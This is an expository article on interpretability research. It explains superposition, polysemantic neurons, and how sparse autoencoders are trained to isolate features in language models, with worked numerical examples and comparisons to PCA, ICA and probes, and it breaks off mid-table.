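# Isolating Individual Features in Neural Networks: Sparse Autoencoders and the Evidence for True Features

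## What is a feature, and why is a neuron usually not one?

A neural network computes its output through long lists of numbers, and explaining the output requires knowing what those numbers represent. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that the network represents as a separate unit. A single neuron in a language model is usually not a feature, because it typically responds to several things with no evident connection. Feature-isolation methods try to separate these mixed responses. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a few recurring components at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both applied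 this method to language models. It is still an open question whether the components are the network's own features or only a convenient way to describe its activity.

### Tokens, vectors and neurons

The models in both papers are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Each token is first converted to a list of numbers, and a stack of layers adds to that list. Each layer contains attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the same list, called the *residual stream*. The final state of the stream is therefore the sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context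 to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. A last matrix multiplication converts that sum into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the function is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU's 512 outputs are the layer's neurons. An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, whether those are the MLP's neurons or the state of the residual stream. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space.

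### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*; a unit that responded to only one of the four would be *monosemantic*. The image classifier Inception v1 also has polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite curve detectors in the same classifier as examples of monosemantic neurons, but add that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

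We can't tell from a high activation on a polysemantic neuron which of its triggers was present. A network can also represent a property without having a neuron dedicated to it. In the model with the citation neuron, for example, the neuron that most closely tracks Arabic script responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

The case for looking at single coordinates is even weaker in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model computes exactly the same outputs, yet every coordinate means something different. So nothing makes one set of axes better than another. In the MLP, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes and encourages features to line up with them during training,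 but the citation neuron shows that this doesn't guarantee alignment.

### Features as directions

Features that do not sit on the axes can still be directions, that is, fixed patterns across all the coordinates at once. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that an activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum of such patterns:

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present on the current token, with zero meaning it is absent. For a real network the sum only approximates $x$, and Bricken and colleagues add a constant vector to it. The hypothesis is only that the network stores features linearly. The network may still need many nonlinear steps to compute a feature, such as whether a passage is sarcastic.

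The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that directions are easy for the network to use. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several.

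How much this establishes depends on the version of the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as models that store the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is so loose that it is hard to say what would refute it. The evidence also depends on which property is tested. The survey describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some property, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear storage. The same kind of probe distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 percent accuracy.

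Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that two words differ by a constant offset, another is that a probe can read a property out of a vector, and a third is that the vector is a sum of feature directions. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, relies on the third claim to isolate features.

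### More features than dimensions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a 512-dimensional space has room for 512. If feature directions had to be perpendicular, the sum above could include no more features than the space has dimensions. *Superposition* is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues, building on an older idea, proposed it as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. The overlap between directions can be small, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But overlap still causes interference, which means that reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

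For example, three features in a plane can have unit directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. We can read each feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with its direction and then applying a ReLU.

| Active, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Readouts along $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_3$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
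| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference, so three features fit into two dimensions without loss. When two are active, the readout identifies the right pair but at half their true strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, leaving the same vector as when none is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell these last two cases apart.

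*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue, and a dark red and a medium salmon end up at the same point. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of red, green and blue are ever present. The half strengths in the middle row of the table are therefore a shortcoming of the simple readout, and a decoder that assumes at most two active features could recover both at full strength.

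So superposition is useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning absent on most tokens. If each of the three features is independently active on one token in a hundred, two or more are active together on about 3 tokens in 10,000. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active together on half of all tokens. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for a smaller case, in which two on-off features share a single line and point in opposite directions along it. If each is on with probability $p$, the readout is wrong only when both are on, and the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the line represents only one feature and the other is always read as absent, the expected squared error is $p$. Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is fifty times smaller.

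Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained a small network to pass five synthetic features of unequal importance through a two-dimensional bottleneck and rebuild them with a ReLU at the output. When the features were dense, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon, with some interference. The ReLU was essential. In a companion experiment with twenty features and five dimensions, a purely linear network kept only the five most important features, regardless of sparsity.

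Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved a sufficient level of sparsity for a simplified setting, where features are either on or off and their directions are well spread. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, the ReLU readout identifies exactly which features are active with high probability, as long as the average number of active features is at most on the order of $d / \log n$. All of this assumes the feature directions are known. Nobody has a list of them for a trained language model, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

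Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes and we rotate both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the feature directions rather than by how neurons respond.

In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the next token perfectly after A but faces three equally likely tokens the rest of the time. The average loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the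 loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The same group also trained models under constraints that rule out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, which is a large part of why the group turned to methods that extract features from a trained network.

### Interpretable, used, basic

Researchers test whether a direction matters to a network by intervening on it. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution to see how the output changes. *Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run of the model into a run on a different input and measures how the output shifts. *Steering* raises or lowers a value to change the output in a chosen way. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method that starts from the difference between the activation vectors for two opposed prompts, such as "love" and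 "hate".

Evidence about a direction can support three claims that are easy to confuse. A direction is interpretable if someone can describe when it is active and the description stays accurate on new text. The network uses the direction if changing it changes what the later layers compute and, as a result, the output. The direction is one of the network's basic units if it is one of the $f_i$ in the sum, rather than a mixture of several or a fragment of one. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels, but they also distinguish the recovery of the directions from the effects of an intervention.

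An interpretable direction may have no role in the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues note that a method which learns from activations alone could in theory pick up structure in the text that is irrelevant to the network's function. A direction can also be both interpretable and influential but not a basic unit. In the plane above, the direction halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is a mixture of the two. Pushing $x$ along it still raises both readouts, so steering works, and "feature 1 or feature 2 is present" is a fair description of when it is active. Conversely, a basic unit might have no description that a person would recognise. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting how proteins fold, might rely on before any chemist understands it.

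The claim about basic units is also the hardest to check, because the field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car" alongside cat and car. They also considered defining it as a property that humans understand, but that would exclude the AlphaFold case. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. A year later, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

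## Which methods try to isolate features, and what does each assume?

The field has no settled definition of a feature, so no method can search for features directly. Each method instead finds directions with some measurable property, such as high variance or rare activity, on the assumption that features have that property too. Like the linear representation hypothesis, most of these methods describe an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, but here the directions come from the method. These directions make up the method's *dictionary*, and their weights on the current token are the *coefficients*. We can expect the directions to match the network's own $f_i$ only if the method's assumption is right.

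### Neurons and principal components

Reading neurons one at a time treats each neuron's axis as a feature direction. This needs no optimisation, but it assumes that training has aligned the features with those axes. In a comment accompanying the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, describes repeating part of their work on another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for only 4 percent of the directions that his sparse autoencoder learned, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4 percent, and the other 92 percent were spread over many neurons. If those directions resemble the network's features, reading single neurons misses most of the features.

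Transformers tend to store some information along individual coordinates of the residual stream, a side effect researchers attribute to the limited numerical precision of the training algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless found those coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. It can return no more directions than the space has dimensions. The first $K$ principal components reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error that any $K$ directions can achieve. However, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out that reconstruction error alone determines only the subspace that the directions span. Any other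 $K$ directions that span the same subspace do equally well, because the coefficients can be adjusted to give the same reconstruction. PCA settles on particular directions by requiring them to be perpendicular and ordering them by variance. Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, so PCA cannot recover the full set.

In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart. If exactly one feature is active on each token, and each is active equally often, the variance is 0.5 along every direction in the plane. Every pair of perpendicular directions therefore fits PCA's criterion equally well, and no such pair can include more than one of the three features.

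PCA suits data that form a Gaussian cloud, whose shape depends only on the correlations between pairs of coordinates. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) uses photographs of natural scenes to illustrate what PCA misses in other data. The first few principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches look like stripes at various angles. These stripes come from the dominance of coarse, slowly varying patterns of brightness, not from the edges in the scenes. Images with the same mix of spatial frequencies but scrambled phases have no edges, yet they give components that look identical.

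### Directions with non-Gaussian activity

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that each activation vector is a mixture of sources that vary independently. It looks for directions along which the values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve (a Gaussian). A sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian, so values along an arbitrary direction, which picks up a little of many features, should look roughly Gaussian. Values along the direction of a single sparse feature should instead be near zero on most tokens and occasionally large.

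We can measure the difference with *kurtosis*, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is on for one token in a hundred has a kurtosis of about 98. An equal mixture of a hundred such independent features has a kurtosis of about 4, so it is hard to tell from a Gaussian.

Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why ICA did best among the alternatives they compared with sparse autoencoders. Their more direct test supports it only weakly. Across the directions they examined, the correlation between how heavy-tailed or skewed a direction's activity was and how well a written description predicted that activity was at most 0.24. Standard ICA also returns no more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot find all the features in superposition even where the reasoning holds. Properties of text are also often far from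 independent. For example, legal vocabulary and references to court cases tend to appear together.

### Probes for concepts named in advance

To train a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, then collects texts with and without it, records the activation vectors, and fits the direction that best separates the two groups, commonly by logistic regression. The researcher therefore knows what the direction is supposed to mean, which none of the unsupervised methods guarantees.

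Probes are hard to beat at detecting a named concept. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses two large evaluations. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used the *latents*, or learned units, of a sparse autoencoder did no better than one that used the language model's activation vectors directly. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four baselines, including logistic regression, outperformed the sparse autoencoder. Peng and colleagues suggest that the latents lose information, since they rebuild the activation vector only approximately. These results are weak evidence against latents as basic units, because a probe can combine many features into one direction if that separates the texts better.

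A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the property, because the probe is fitted to activation vectors and labels, not to the network's output. For example, if a vector identifies the current word, a probe might recover the number of letters in that word even if no later layer uses it. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

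The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction that stores it. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 120 degrees apart, a linear readout of feature 1 must be perpendicular to $f_2$ to avoid interference from feature 2, which puts it 30 degrees away from $f_1$.

The larger limitation is that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for, as the Othello probes illustrate. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody has specified.

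### Sparse dictionaries

*Sparse dictionary learning* needs no list of concepts and allows more directions than dimensions. It assumes that each activation vector combines only a few directions out of a large set. In the formulation that Wang and colleagues give, the method looks for a dictionary $D$ of $K$ unit-length directions, and a list of coefficients $z_j$ for each activation vector $x_j$, that solve

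$$\min_{D,\,z}\ \sum_j \lVert x_j - D z_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } m \text{ non-zero entries in each } z_j$$

Here $m$ is much smaller than $K$. PCA minimises the same error, but it limits the number of directions in the dictionary and lets all of them be active at once. In the plane with one active feature per token, a dictionary of three directions with one non-zero coefficient per token rebuilds the data exactly only if the directions lie along $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, up to sign. Sparsity therefore identifies the feature directions in this example, which variance could not.

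Cunningham and colleagues define the goal as a dictionary in which every network feature has a close match. A dictionary could meet this goal and still contain directions that match no network feature.

Even with the right dictionary, finding the coefficients is difficult. A vector from a 512-neuron layer gives 512 equations, but a dictionary of 4,096 directions has 4,096 unknown coefficients, so infinitely many combinations can fit. Under suitable conditions, only one of them is sparse enough, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Classical algorithms therefore approximate the solution. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds the direction that best matches the still-unexplained part of the vector, refits the coefficients, and repeats. K-SVD alternates between finding coefficients for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those coefficients.

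The preference for few active directions can also produce the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network stores "the word *the*" and "a physics text" as two separate features. Representing *the* in a physics text with those features takes two active directions, but a single direction for the combination takes only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the combination. Bricken and colleagues say this may have happened in their own results, although they suspect that the network does store some such combinations as single features.

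### From image patches to transformers

Olshausen and Field developed their method to explain the visual cortex. It describes each image patch as a sum of learned patterns and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. One of the penalties they tried was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, now known as the *L1 penalty*. Both 2023 papers also use it. This penalty favours activity concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, while (0.71, 0.71), a vector of about the same length, has a penalty of 1.42. The algorithm finds the best coefficients for each patch and then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the average error over many patches.

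The algorithm recovered the known components of artificial images, including components that were not perpendicular. When trained on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, it learned small, oriented patterns at several scales. These closely resemble the patterns that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field could therefore compare their result with independent measurements, but nobody has a comparable standard for a language model.

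The photograph experiment used fewer patterns (192) than each patch had pixels (256). *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, examined the case of more patterns than dimensions. When patterns overlap like this, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given input, and the coefficients can no longer be a purely linear function of the input. In a sparse autoencoder, the ReLU provides the nonlinearity.

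Word embeddings came next. Bricken and colleagues report that Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues each used sparse coding to find linear structure in embeddings, and that Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to all layers of a 12-layer transformer's residual stream at once. Bricken and colleagues describe the resulting dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than dimensions, which would be too few to separate features in superposition.

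The toy models of Elhage and colleagues gave researchers a new reason to use dictionary learning in 2022, because a network in superposition should produce the kind of data the method assumes. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published an interim report on sparse autoencoders. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the technique worked on simulated data but did not at first work well on real models. The same post lists Trenton Bricken at Anthropic as having successfully repeated the simulated experiment. Both 2023 papers credit the interim report. Sharkey is a co-author of one, and the other acknowledges that his group had concentrated on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches.

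### Training a network without superposition

Another of those approaches was to train networks that have no superposition. Bricken and colleagues expected such networks to perform worse, but thought even a poor monosemantic model would be valuable for research. They trained networks to have sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. Features could not overlap in that case, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

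The earlier example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features helps explain why. Language models train on *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The neuron splits the four features into those it fires on and the rest. A group of $n$ features leaves $n$ equally likely next tokens, so its cross-entropy is $\ln n$. If training minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities instead, the group's loss would be $1 - 1/n$.

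| The neuron fires on | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ½ |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for the polysemantic neuron than for the monosemantic one, while squared error is the same for both. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which is why Bricken and colleagues thought sparsity could work there after failing in the language model itself. In this example, though, squared error only removes the incentive to mix features, without adding one to keep them apart.

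The example also depends on the network having fewer neurons than features, since features would not need to share neurons if each had its own. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. They based this conclusion on their training experiments and on the assumption that a language model has more useful features than neurons.

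Milder interventions had mixed results. An activation function called SoLU made more neurons interpretable but apparently made others less so. Earlier attempts also added L1 penalties to neurons or pruned them, but Cunningham and colleagues note that such constraints make state-of-the-art models difficult to train and do not always improve interpretability.

### The choice of a weak algorithm

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary algorithms on trained networks before they chose the sparse autoencoder, which they call a weak algorithm. One reason for the choice was that a sparse autoencoder can train on very large datasets. They used 8 billion activation vectors because they thought a model trained on diverse text would have features that a small sample could not reveal.

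Bricken and colleagues also suspected that the iterative algorithms might be too strong. A network certainly does not solve an NP-hard problem at every layer, so an algorithm that works through many steps on a single vector might extract features that the network itself cannot access. In the three-feature plane, a decoder limited to at most two active features recovers the original strengths, but a network that reads the vector in one step has only the halved values from the simple readout to act on. A sparse autoencoder computes each coefficient with one weighted sum and one ReLU, much as a neuron computes its output, so Bricken and colleagues expected its ability to recover features to be similar to the network's.

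The argument is plausible, but the match is only approximate. In a deep network, several layers in sequence can extract more than one such step can. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, little besides matrix multiplication and normalisation lies between the neurons and the logits, so an autoencoder with a ReLU might separate things that the rest of the network cannot. Interventions on the latents offer an independent check, because the autoencoder is trained without using the network's output.

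## How does a sparse autoencoder separate superposed features?

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector $x$ in two steps. The *encoder* turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $c$, and the *decoder* turns $c$ into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,c = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Each number in $c$ is the activation of one latent. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ and entry $i$ of the bias $b$ determine when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_d$, written $d_i$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The *expansion factor* is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activation vector. With 4,096 latents and 512-dimensional vectors, the expansion factor is 8, and each matrix has about 2 million entries.

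Nothing in these equations makes the directions $d_i$ match the network's own $f_i$. Any match has to come from training, which adjusts the matrices and the bias to reduce a loss. Cunningham and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the penalty is $\alpha$ times the sum of the activations. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

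### What the penalty rewards

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately without isolating features. For example, it could copy any 512-number vector exactly with 1,024 latents, using one for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. We would learn nothing from these latents beyond the coordinates.

The L1 penalty favours some latent directions over others. Suppose a feature of strength 1 lies midway between two perpendicular latents, at 45 degrees to each. The two latents can reconstruct it exactly with activations of 0.71 each, at a penalty of $1.41\alpha$. A single latent along the feature's own direction reconstructs it with an activation of 1, at a penalty of only $\alpha$, so the penalty favours that direction.

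This pressure weakens as the latents get closer to the feature. Two latents at an angle $\theta$ on either side of it incur a total penalty of $\alpha / \cos\theta$, which is only $1.02\alpha$ at 10 degrees, so the penalty does little to stop two similar latents from sharing one feature.

The same penalty can also favour a false direction, as in the earlier example of *the* in a physics text. If two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, always fire together, representing them with separate latents incurs a penalty of $2\alpha$. Their sum has length 1.41, so a single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct it exactly with a penalty of $1.41\alpha$. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together.

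This can happen even when features coincide only some of the time. Suppose feature 1 marks computer code and feature 2 marks Python, so feature 2 appears only alongside feature 1. Both dictionaries below have two latents and reconstruct everything exactly.

| Directions of the two latents | Penalty on other code | Penalty on Python |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $\alpha$ | $2\alpha$ |
| $f_1$ and the merged direction | $\alpha$ | $1.41\alpha$ |

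The second dictionary has the lower loss, but its "code" latent no longer fires on Python. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because a specific latent has taken over cases that belong to a general one.

The sparsity penalty makes a latent reconstruct its feature too weakly, even when the latent's direction is exactly right. If the latent has activation $c$ on a feature of strength 2, the loss is $(2 - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = 2 - \alpha/2$. Near $c = 2$, a small reduction in the activation adds almost no squared error but lowers the penalty in proportion to the reduction. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the latent reconstructs the feature at strength 1.8. Any feature stronger than 0.2 is reduced by the same 0.2, so one of strength 0.5 loses 40 percent, and features of strength 0.2 or less disappear from the reconstruction.

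This underestimation is called *shrinkage*. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which $\alpha = 1$ and the autoencoder rebuilds a feature of strength 1 at strength one half. They also found that autoencoders trained on real language models produced reconstructions that were systematically too short, and that in a one-layer model the shortfall grew as they raised the penalty.

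### Training, step by step

Researchers run the language model over a large body of text and save the activation vectors from one layer. Cunningham and colleagues collected between 5 and 50 million vectors and trained on the full set one to three times. Training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many passages. They trained for a million steps, using a batch of 8,192 new vectors at each step. At each step, a standard optimiser called Adam adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss on the current batch.

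Without a further constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations instead of making them sparser. If every decoder direction doubles in length and every activation halves, the penalty halves but the reconstruction stays the same. Both 2023 papers therefore hold each decoder direction at length 1. Bricken and colleagues first reset the lengths after every step, but the reset cancels part of the update Adam has just computed. They got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of the gradient that points along each direction before taking the step.

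*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a later version of the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Doubling the lengths and halving the activations then leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths can vary freely.

Researchers also track how often each latent fires, because some become *dead latents*, which never fire and rarely recover by themselves. If a latent's weighted sum is negative on every token, its output is always zero. A small change to its weights doesn't change that output or the loss, so training has no gradient with which to adjust them. Cunningham and colleagues found this problem in MLP layers, where fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons. That leaves fewer usable latents than neurons, although a large dictionary is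 meant to provide more.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by *resampling* them, which means giving them new weights during training. They did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. They identify every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. They compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 vectors.
3. For each dead latent they draw one of these vectors, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with twice the loss is therefore four times as likely to be drawn.
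4. They scale that vector to length 1 and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. They point the encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the bias to zero.
6. They reset Adam's running statistics for all the weights they have changed.

The new latent initially points toward an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Its short encoder row makes it fire only weakly at first, which limits the disruption to the other latents. The loss still jumps after each resampling, and resampling too often makes training diverge.

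A count of dead latents can miss latents that fire but are useless. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in 10 million. Almost none were interpretable, and the researchers considered them an artefact of training. Neel Nanda found no dead latents in his replication, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95 percent of them fired at once. The direction reappeared when he retrained from different random starting weights, so he suspected it reflected something real in the language model, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

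Dead latents become a bigger problem in larger autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, cite one in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own tests up to 90 percent died when they did nothing to prevent it. They initialized each encoder row parallel to its latent's decoder direction and added a loss that gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7 percent of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4.

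*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts this auxiliary loss to transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding their own input.

### Tied and untied weights

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) *tied* the weights, making each encoder row identical to the corresponding decoder column, so a latent detects a feature with the same direction that it writes. Bricken and colleagues (2023) left the weights untied, so the two directions can differ.

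| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | One, in the encoder | One in the encoder, plus a shared vector that the encoder subtracts from the input and the decoder adds back |
| Squared error | Sum over the coordinates | Mean over the coordinates |

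Because the two papers define the squared error differently, their penalty coefficients cannot be compared directly. For a 512-number vector, a coefficient of $\lambda$ in the loss of Bricken and colleagues has the same effect as $\alpha = 512\lambda$ in the formula above.

Bricken and colleagues added the shared bias because their autoencoder failed without it on toy problems whose data had a constant offset. The bias lets the latents describe how a vector differs from a typical one. They initialized it to the geometric median of the data, a kind of average that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

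Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons for tying the encoder and decoder weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or very similar. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs, and it leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, but on MLP activations performance fell somewhat, and separate matrices kept more latents alive.

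Using separate encoder and decoder weights can reduce interference because, as with linear probes, the best direction for reading a feature may not be the one that stores it. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a dot product of 0.3, a tied latent for feature 1 reads 0.3 when only feature 2 is active, whereas an untied encoder can use a row perpendicular to $f_2$. In 512 dimensions, a row can't be perpendicular to every other feature in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, because their directions generally span the whole space. But it can be nearly perpendicular to the features that would interfere most often.

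Bricken and colleagues saw this in three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which helped to tell the kinds apart.

In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. He concluded that the two should not be tied, because the encoder direction serves to minimize interference while the decoder direction approximates the feature itself. On this reasoning, the decoder direction is the better candidate for $f_i$.

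A large angle can also indicate a bad latent. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) multiply each encoder row by its decoder column to get an alignment score. If the decoder direction has length 1, the score is the value the encoder computes, before adding the bias, for a feature of strength 1 along that direction. In trained autoencoders for three language models, the latents fell into two groups, one well aligned and the other with scores near zero. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger autoencoder (correlation 0.65) and somewhat more likely to have an accurate written explanation (0.32). Brzozowski and Chung suspect that latents with scores near zero are artefacts.

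Their score is compatible with Nanda's finding because it depends on length as well as angle. For example, an encoder row of length 2 at 60 degrees to a decoder direction of length 1 has a score of 1. Such a latent reads its own feature correctly, and its encoder row can still be angled to respond less to other features.

Brzozowski and Chung also compared tied with untied weights in autoencoders with 16,384 latents. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse. Their own method fixes every alignment score at 1 and leaves the rest of the encoder row free. It reduced dead latents to near zero and improved reconstruction, although they tested it on only two language models. They also report closer agreement between training runs.

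### Later designs

Besides causing shrinkage, a ReLU encoder has trouble suppressing interference. Suppose a tied latent represents feature 1, and again let $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a dot product of 0.3. The latent should output 1 when only feature 1 is active and 0 when only feature 2 is.

| Rule for latent 1 | Output when only feature 1 is active | Output when only feature 2 is active |
|---|---|---|
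| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.3 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
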